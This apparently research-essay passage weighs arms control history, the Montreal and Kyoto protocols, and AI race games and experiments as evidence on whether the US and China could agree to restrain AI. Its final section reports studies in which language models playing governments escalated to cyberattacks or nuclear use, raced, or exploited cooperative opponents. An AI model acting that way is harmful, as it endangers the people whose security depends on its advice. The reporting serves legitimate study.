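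Japan's leading delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower ceiling because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, also believed that the United States could build ships almost without limit, but concluded that Japan had to prepare as fully as possible for war. The minister's reasoning was sounder, because a ratio of 60% was slightly more than Japan already had and far more than it could expect after a race against an economy more than five times as large.

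Japan also received something like a side payment. The United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home, according to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). The bargain also let Japan keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. In exchange, the United States finished two nearly complete battleships and Britain could build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018).

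The United States' decision to sign is harder to explain. It was the country most likely to win a building race, so on the even-costs argument it should have been the reluctant one. Domestic politics explains much of the decision. Voters had rejected Wilson's agenda, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw that limiting armaments was popular. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an article from two months after the conference, attributes the mood to the reaction against arms that usually follows a great war. The United States could trade away a lead that its voters did not want to pay for, though the half-built ships made its threat to take that lead more believable.

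Coe and Vaynman emphasize that battleships are hard to hide. They take years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear about any that a rival began. The treaty therefore needed no inspectors, and none of the main parties wanted them. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak their defenses in the Philippines were. British officials feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it if inspections revealed how low British stocks of war material had fallen.

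The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military use began. In this respect, AI data centers are more like aircraft than battleships. Coe and Vaynman mention that a similar difficulty with motorized armies could have been avoided by banning civilian motor vehicles as well. Such a ban would have been easier to verify, but countries would have had to give up cars and trucks. A cap on all advanced chips would involve the same kind of trade-off.

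The Washington treaty and its London successors restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s. Governments kept building other weapons, and Japan and Germany cheated on the naval limits, then abandoned them after political changes at home.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty of 1972

By the early 1970s, neither superpower had a clear lead in nuclear weapons overall. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited systems for shooting down such missiles and had no end date.

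| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Missile-defense sites | 2, later 1 | 2, later 1 |

The higher Soviet ceilings are misleading because they did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. Near parity here meant that each side led in something different.

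The United States also expected to lead in missile defense, yet it agreed to equal limits. According to Maurer, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defenses than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they began to favor a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

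In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two missile defense sites for each country, and the Soviet side accepted the principle at once. Laird and Packard then came to believe that Congress would fund four sites, and the Defense Department pressed for a four-to-one advantage. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, eventually decided that the Soviet Union would accept nothing less.

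Even so, the defense officials saw the treaty as a way to compete. It allowed research on advanced systems and some testing, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A ban on all testing would have been easier to verify, but the defense officials accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of building defenses later. Other American officials, such as the chief negotiator Gerard Smith, thought missile defenses made war more likely and welcomed the treaty as a permanent limit on them. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001.

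Maurer concludes that a treaty is not in itself evidence that rivals are becoming more cooperative. He describes four ways in which a state might come to sign a treaty that gives its rival an advantage:

- The rival tricks it.
- Its leader is politically weak and needs a success at home.
- Each side gains an advantage in a different area, as in the Pacific in 1922.
- Each side expects the treaty to work in its own favor over time.

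The last of these complicates the earlier point that optimism on both sides prevents agreement. If each government expects a treaty to give it an advantage over the other, both may sign, though at least one will probably regret it.

In a later book, Maurer argues that a central American aim in SALT was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was strong. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, instead portrays Nixon and Kissinger as indifferent to the details and anxious for a deal before the 1972 election. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Laird and Packard, rather than Nixon and Kissinger, did most of the pushing for advantage in missile defense. Cameron (2020) adds in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.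 On that view, they could cooperate whether or not they were equal, because they shared an interest in preserving that dominance.

Historians also disagree about whether SALT slowed the arms race. Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that American–Soviet agreements in general probably kept the race from getting worse. The working paper *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that SALT I spurred the race and led to a sizable buildup. The ceilings covered launchers, so both countries could keep adding warheads to their existing missiles by using MIRVs, which are warheads that share a missile but fly to separate targets.

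Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT with an American proposal of 1964 to freeze both countries' missiles and bombers. The freeze required inspectors, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials privately doubted they could accept. It would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it another reason to refuse. By 1972 satellites had made inspectors unnecessary, but the gap in numbers had also closed. The comparison therefore supports parity about as well as it supports satellites as the explanation for SALT.

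### The INF Treaty of 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit targets across Europe, and the United States had no comparable land-based missiles there. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American ones from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In 1981 President Reagan proposed to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union refused, and it left the talks when the American missiles arrived.

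Talks resumed in 1985, and on 8 December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. To reach zero, the Soviet Union, which had more of these missiles, destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846.

Supporters of building up in order to bargain often cite this treaty. In 1981 Reagan was asking the Soviet Union to give up existing missiles in return for the United States cancelling planned ones. After 1983 the United States could offer to remove missiles that were already in Europe and threatened Moscow at very short notice. Racing probably did help to produce an agreement in this case.

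But the agreement took four more years, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had replaced the Soviet leaders who had refused. Some observers Maurer cites attribute his concessions to his weak position at home. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about both governments probably made the treaty possible. American officials could not tell whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers noticed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would try to cheat, a treaty is hardly worthwhile, but if political change cuts that to 50%, a treaty with strict inspections becomes worth the risk.

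The inspections were hard to design because the missiles were small, mobile and easy to hide from satellites. The United States first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. It then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections.

One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers eventually designed a narrower solution, a sensor at the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by the size of their second stages without revealing anything else about the SS-25. The sensor is a useful precedent for the chip and network sensors that researchers have proposed for AI, though those would have to recognize a kind of computation instead of measuring a missile part.

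Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty largely to a change in how both sides saw inspections. Soviet political leaders came to believe that inspections would embarrass their generals but do little to weaken the country. This explanation is only partly persuasive, because leaders who already wanted a treaty had good reason to decide that inspections were harmless. Their desire for an agreement may have changed their view of inspections as much as their view of inspections made them want an agreement.

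### Whether parity explains the pattern

The four outcomes track the ability to detect violations more closely than they track parity between the rivals. The naval powers and the SALT negotiators limited weapons they could already observe. The INF negotiators found a way to inspect that both sides could tolerate, which nobody had in 1946. Talks on aircraft between the world wars failed even though they included powers of similar strength, which also suggests that parity was not enough.

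Coe and Vaynman do not directly test whether equal rivals find it easier to agree, and their theory has mixed implications. A wide gap can make the weaker side fear inspections, as Iraq did, but the side with better technology has more secrets to lose, as the CIA feared in 1951. Near equals may need stricter inspections if a small advantage would decide the contest. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change less. Their theory implies that having similar forces matters less than whether each side would risk about as much by admitting inspectors.

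Those risks probably differ in kind for the United States and China. American companies have more advanced methods to protect, while the Chinese government keeps far more about its country secret. The Cold War had a similar imbalance. American officials thought their open society put them at a disadvantage, so they usually demanded inspections, which Soviet officials usually refused. Coe and Vaynman expect two open societies to reach agreements more easily than two closed ones.

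In two of the cases, the leader also signed partly because domestic politics had made its lead less valuable. American voters had tired of battleships by 1921, and Congress resisted missile defenses in 1969. That is less likely with AI because private companies pay for most of the American lead, so Congress could not make that lead less valuable simply by refusing to fund it.

Four cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They differ in leaders, technology and public opinion, so several explanations fit each outcome. They are also famous, and were chosen with the results already known. Failed proposals are less well documented, and including more of them would make agreement look rarer, however large or small the gap between the rivals.

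More importantly, all four concern countable weapons. A battleship takes years to build and has no civilian use, whereas AI software is easy to copy, and civilian and military systems can run in the same data centers. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for this reason. The naval treaty and SALT are therefore better guides to limiting chips or large data centers than to limiting what AI systems can do.

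### Evidence from larger samples

Vaynman has compiled a list of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. The list includes agreements between evenly matched rivals and between very unequal ones, so parity is not a requirement. But some of the unequal agreements, such as the Treaty of Versailles, are terms that the winners of a war imposed on the losers. Those are weak evidence about when a state that is ahead will restrain itself. To find out whether parity helps, a researcher would also have to count the pairs of rivals that never signed an agreement and measure how unequal they were.

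Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their examples account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The problem of inspections therefore arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, though the figure does not show how often it prevented a treaty.

Most statistical research on arms races is about whether they lead to war. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had split the two world wars into many separate disputes, which made the link look much stronger. In 1983, Paul Diehl corrected for this and measured military buildups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became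 wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his sample did not follow one.

Neither Wallace nor Diehl tested whether arms races make treaties more or less likely, and the two effects could occur together. The 1983 missile deployments came during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, but they also gave both sides something to trade in 1987.

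## Climate and ozone treaties as tests of the even-costs argument

Environmental treaties test the even-costs argument more directly than arms control does, because economists have estimated what some of them would cost each country. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave easier terms to poorer countries, including China. The U.S. Senate approved it unanimously. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases but set no limits for poorer countries, again including China, and the United States never joined.

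### Kyoto and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

In 1995 governments agreed that the coming climate protocol would set new limits only for industrialized countries. Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel responded with the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), which named China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea among the exempt countries. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period", or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate adopted it by 95 votes to 0.

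The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. American negotiators tried and failed to persuade the large developing countries to accept limits later. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, writing that it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the American economy.

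The United States refused to accept a burden that its future rival would escape, but this supports the even-costs argument less strongly than it seems to, because the resolution contained two separate objections. Even if China had accepted the same burden, the Senate could still have refused because the treaty cost too much. The Senate had also accepted in 1988, with the Montreal Protocol, the kind of unevenness that it rejected in 1997. As *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) points out, that treaty did not bind developing countries within the same period as developed ones either.

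Kyoto also required uneven cuts from the countries it did bind, although their targets looked similar. By 2008–2012 the United States had to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, Japan to 6% below and the European Union to 8% below. But Germany's emissions had already fallen 10% by 1997, after East German industry collapsed. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and was already 30% below it. American emissions had grown, so the United States faced by far the largest real cuts.

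Negotiators call this the comparability problem. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), by the economist Scott Barrett, gives a later example. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2009 would have cut American emissions in 2020 to 20% below their 2005 level, but only about 7% below their 1990 level. An AI treaty would raise similar arguments, because a single cap on computing power could require the United States to switch off chips while leaving China room to add more.

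The 2009 bill, which the Senate never passed, would also have required an annual report to Congress on whether China and India had adopted standards at least as strict as the American ones.

### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and about a fifth of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by then. China had never set a date for its emissions to stop growing, so the announcement answered part of the Byrd–Hagel objection.

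The costs were still not obviously even. Mitch McConnell, soon to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. That was an exaggeration, because China would have to build a great deal of clean power to meet its target. But its emissions could keep rising while American emissions fell.

The announcement made the Paris Agreement of December 2015 easier to reach. The two countries produced more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, and other governments could no longer use the standoff between them as a reason to wait. But most of the agreement's design predated the announcement. China and other developing countries had offered voluntary targets around the Copenhagen conference of 2009. In 2011 governments had agreed that the next deal would apply to every country, and in 2013 they had invited each country to choose its own contribution.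 Some agreement in Paris was therefore likely anyway, and the announcement probably helped mainly by widening participation and raising confidence.

Governments accepted much weaker legal obligations to get there. Kyoto's targets were legally binding, though poorly enforced. Under the Paris Agreement, a country must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the pledge, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. The U.S. Senate was a large part of the reason. Obama could join without its approval only if the agreement created no binding emissions target, and on the last day of the talks American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets.

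The president had brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and a later president could withdraw the same way. Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017, complaining that China could do as it liked for 13 years, although the United States had chosen its own target. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Also that month, he ordered the United States to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

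China stayed in the Paris Agreement both times the United States withdrew, and in 2025 it promised to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This is mild evidence that an agreement can survive one side's exit. But it also suggests that China made its pledges mainly to serve its own interests, such as cleaner air and its large solar and battery industries, and less because of what the United States gave in return.

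The Paris Agreement shows that countries can make costs more even by keeping them small. If each government promises roughly what it already plans to do, none has much reason to refuse. The United States and China could both sign an AI agreement for the same reason if each set its own limits, but that would be poor evidence that either would accept a verified cap on training.

### The Montreal Protocol

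Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In the 1987 negotiations, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted only to freeze them. The two sides settled on a 50% cut by 1998, and later agreements required a complete phase-out.

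Sunstein argues that the United States treated the ozone and climate treaties so differently because it expected to gain from one and lose from the other. The figures for Montreal are contemporary estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and those for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

| Billions of dollars, United States only | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
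|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if the United States acted alone | +1,352 | −325 |

These numbers probably exaggerate the contrast. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and gave relatively high weight to benefits in the distant future, and Sunstein accepts that similar choices would greatly raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates were published in 2000, so they cannot have influenced the 1997 vote. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the same balance, which seems right given how public the dispute over Kyoto's cost was.

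The table helps explain why the Senate accepted uneven terms in the ozone treaty and refused them in the climate treaty. When an agreement is worth 170 times what it costs, a government can accept terms that let others do less. The participation condition therefore predicts the two votes better than the even-costs argument does.

American industry also had reasons to support the treaty. The United States had banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, so the treaty partly imposed on other countries a cost that Americans had already paid. DuPont, the world's largest producer, was making progress on substitutes and could expect to sell them abroad. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret. The country with the technological lead pressed for restraint because its lead was in the products that would replace CFCs. Frontier AI companies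 have no comparable substitute to sell.

### Payments and trade bans

The United States still needed poorer countries to join. The EPA projected that the world would lose 50% of its ozone layer by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the protocol. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90% of the CFCs. The protocol therefore let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a limit for ten years, and gave them another ten years to halve it.

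A 1990 amendment added a fund, initially about $400 million, through which rich countries paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*), which is small compared with the estimated American gains.

The protocol also banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. The ban made staying out less attractive, so smaller payments could persuade countries to join. For example, a country that would lose 3 by joining would need a payment of more than 3. If it would lose 2 in trade by staying out, any payment above 1 would be enough.

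India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, when the ban was shrinking its potential export market and the fund offered to help with the costs. In 2015, shortly before signing the Paris Agreement, India announced that it would double its coal production. Barrett told the outlet that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders".

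Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that because no authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or comply with it, a successful treaty must give states incentives to do both. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. Barrett's later article sets three requirements: countries must join, comply, and change their behavior substantially. Meeting only one or two of these is easy. After the United States abandoned Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, so the protocol kept its members by weakening its requirements.

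Other countries also have to be willing to carry out a punishment. Members had their own reason to enforce Montreal's trade ban, because it stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The threat was enough, so they never had to use it. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But that country could insist on a looser limit for that period or refuse to take part. Other members could also ban it from trading emission permits, but this would hurt those who had been trading with it. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave and faced no penalty.

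### Whether payment could have saved Kyoto

Side payments worked for Montreal partly because the treaty produced an enormous total gain to share. On the estimates Sunstein uses, Kyoto offered no such gain. With permit trading only among industrialized countries, the United States would have lost $313 billion and the rest of the world would have gained about $192 billion, more than half of it from Russia and other European countries selling spare permits. Even if the rest of the world had given its entire gain to the United States, the United States would still have been about $120 billion worse off.

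Including developing countries in the trading lowers the American cost from $325 billion to $91 billion and the cost to the world as a whole to $59 billion, because companies can pay for cuts wherever they are cheapest. If the benefits stayed the same, the United States would lose $79 billion and everyone else would gain $116 billion. A payment to the United States between those amounts would have left both better off. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett 1998) also finds that Kyoto's total benefits should exceed its costs if countries make the cuts as cheaply as possible.

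Such a payment would have gone to one of the world's richest countries, which had produced 29% of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, compared with China's 8%. Sunstein argues that fairness required payments in the opposite direction. The same conflict could arise between AI rivals, since a country asked to pay the leader may feel that it owes nothing because it is already behind.

Payment can therefore make up for uneven costs when an agreement produces a large total gain, the parties can measure what compliance costs, and they accept who should pay. Montreal met all three conditions. An AI agreement might meet the first if both governments took the risk of catastrophe seriously. The second would be harder to meet. The ozone fund could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody could set an agreed price on a lost chance to build superintelligence first. Compensating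 a country by selling it advanced chips might also make it a stronger military rival, which helping a poorer country replace its refrigerators did not.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that secretly breaks an emissions treaty gains no sudden strategic advantage. Around 2012, some factories secretly began making CFC-11, a chemical banned by the ozone treaty. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions were rising, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell, and the treaty survived about six years of undetected cheating with little lasting damage to the ozone layer. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, a follower that cheated could overtake the halted leader within 12 months.

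Slow enforcement is also tolerable in trade. Barrett cites the World Trade Organization as a treaty system that works. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union won a ruling against them, and Bush lifted them in December 2003, shortly before the EU would have retaliated. The delay of more than a year did limited harm to European steelmakers, but the same delay after a breakout in AI could decide the contest.

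Sunstein stresses that neither treaty posed a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that most worries writers on AI. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. On the estimates he uses, it would have lost from Kyoto even with full compliance. Montreal's success and Kyoto's failure therefore don't show how the United States and China would behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

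AI probably resembles fossil fuels more than CFCs in how widely people use it. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much broader the response has to be. The Montreal Protocol could target a few chemicals that only a few companies made. A treaty on large training runs might be similarly narrow, since few companies can do them, but limits on AI in general would affect most of the economy, as limits on carbon do.

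An AI agreement between the United States and China would have one advantage over climate treaties. Barrett notes that agreements between two parties are easier to enforce because the injured party can punish the violator directly. When one country burns too much coal, the harm spreads across the world, and each victim would rather leave the punishment to others. If either the United States or China broke a limit on AI training, the other would have a strong reason to respond.

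## Simulation games, experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers can put people in an imagined AI race and see whether they compete or hold back, whereas they can't rerun the Kyoto talks with a smaller gap between the United States and China. The players, often former officials in a conference room or people recruited online, have little at stake, but their behavior is a useful check on models that assume every government calculates its payoffs correctly.

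### Role-playing exercises

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams, usually four, play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Its three lead facilitators reviewed the games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in their experience, the companies generally ended up racing each other, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. That fits Katzke and Futerman's warning that a rival may attack a superintelligence project before it is finished.

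The finding about racing companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers built the game around a contest, and people playing a game about a race will tend to race. An independent party questioned the facilitators in a structured way, but the lessons still rest on the facilitators' judgment and are stated in words like "generally" and "sometimes", which can't be turned into frequencies.

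The moderator's rulings also affect the outcome of a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris played by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The American team's choice is some evidence of how well-informed people might act in that position, but the game is not evidence that a ban would make an invasion more likely, because the moderator supplied that link.

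RAND, the research organization behind the prisoner's dilemma report, runs a larger series of games. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players in each two-hour run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The players form a mock Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

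*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to a US–China agreement. The players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has reached what it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

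The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese program or speed up the American one. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive measures, even ones that would bypass normal government procedures.

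Every group faced the same Chinese program, so the capability gap in the scenario cannot explain the split. The players doubted the technical claims they heard, so some may have pictured a closer race than others. But the split fits the models in which restraint depends on how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat. It also suggests that officials within an American government would disagree about restraint, and that a change of officials could change its policy.

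*Two Moonshots* can't show how often such a crisis would end in an agreement, because nobody plays China. An American player can recommend a deal, but no player can accept or refuse it on China's behalf. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in a companion *Infinite Potential* report. Those runs also put the players on an American committee. Girven says the series aims at preparedness rather than prediction.

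Designers can also write an agreement into the scenario. In one tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, the group that proposed a five-year pause, the American administration takes the danger much more seriously than the designers expect a real one to, and leads an international agreement to pause. Such an exercise can show how a pause might break down, but not whether governments would begin one. After a different session, a participant thought the China team, which was in a weak position, should have pushed harder for an early deal. This is only one player's opinion, but it fits the idea that the trailing country has more reason to want an agreement.

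### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, matched them in pairs and had each act as a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 participants. The rules were:

- In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
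- Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did.
- The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each time, so it averaged nine. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, and tied players split them.
- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

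The players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. They had no means of making a binding agreement.

If each player makes the same choice in every round, the rules imply these average results in points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
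| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

At 10%, players have little reason to be careful. At 60% and 90%, the game becomes a stag hunt. A player should stay Safe at 60% only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in caution between 60% and 90%, although one would expect much more at 90% and they had predicted this before collecting data. Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%, where choosing it throughout would leave both players with almost nothing. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

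This casts doubt on the hope that greater danger will by itself produce restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the feared damage from a catastrophe rises. These participants faced an explicit and rising danger but hardly responded to it. Some may have misunderstood how the risk built up, and they stood to lose only a few points rather than a country. But governments would face a harder calculation, because nobody can tell them the probability of an AI catastrophe.

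The rival's choices mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, when the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

To interpret this, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players tend to imitate successful strategies. When imitation was strong, the best strategy at 10% was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The last two strategies differ only in the first move, but when both players use the same one, that move determines whether they always choose Unsafe or always choose Safe. The simulation best matched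 the participants' choices when imitation was weak and random changes of strategy were common, so it explains those choices only in part.

The result in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the model leaves out participants' first choices. After a round in which only the participant had chosen Unsafe, however, the same estimates imply that each step ahead raised the odds by about 19%, so participants who were ahead because they had taken risks did not become more careful.

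The rules also gave players who were behind a reason unrelated to fear to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. A player who was sure to win a nine-round race at 90% would lose more than 10 points on average by choosing Unsafe once more. In a real AI race, though, a careless follower could harm itself and others even if it never caught up.

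All the findings about position and the rival's behavior come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their original predictions failed. They warn that these findings are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. But the findings fit earlier contest experiments the paper reviews, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. They also fit repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which many people copy their partner's last move.

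The most encouraging result for US–China restraint is that participants whose rival had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Safe themselves. This copying suggests that being able to see the other side hold back can help, but also that one visible violation could start a race that neither side wanted. The participants were individuals playing the role of companies, more than half of them from South Africa or Poland, not governments that must answer to generals and voters.

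#### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment does not test the even-costs argument directly. Both players started level and faced the same rules, so any lead came from their own choices. A direct test would give a randomly chosen player a head start, offer both players a binding agreement to stay Safe, and record how often pairs accepted.

The rules of this game already suggest what to expect. At a maximum risk of 60%, two level players would each average 59 points with the agreement and 27.2 if both raced throughout, so both should sign. If one player started a step ahead, the results would be:

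| | Agreement to stay Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 109 | 47.2 |
| Follower | 9 | 18 |

The leader would welcome the agreement because it guarantees victory. The follower would refuse because it is certain to lose either way but scores twice as many points by racing as by keeping the agreement. Both would be better off if the leader transferred between 9 and 61.8 points to the follower.

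So a level race makes agreement easier here, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but in an unequal race the follower is the one reluctant to agree, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. This result depends partly on the rule that losers face no danger. If researchers ran this version, they could also learn whether people accept a fair side payment in practice or refuse it because they dislike finishing second.

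### Language models in the place of governments

Researchers can run thousands of simulated crises cheaply by having language models play the governments. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, models controlled eight imaginary nations while another model described the consequences of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the nations could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed statistically significant escalation at the start. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that arms races developed quickly, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

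The models in that experiment are now several generations old. More importantly, the choice of model can change the result. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes earlier work covering nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in strategic games. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to the situation. If replacing one company's model with another's can make a cooperative simulated nation ruthless, the experiment is better evidence of how companies train models than of how states behave.

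*AI Arms and Influence* also describes a 2024 comparison between language models and national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to distinguish properly between kinds of opponent. The last failure is serious for international AI agreements because whether to trust an agreement depends so much on the kind of rival involved.

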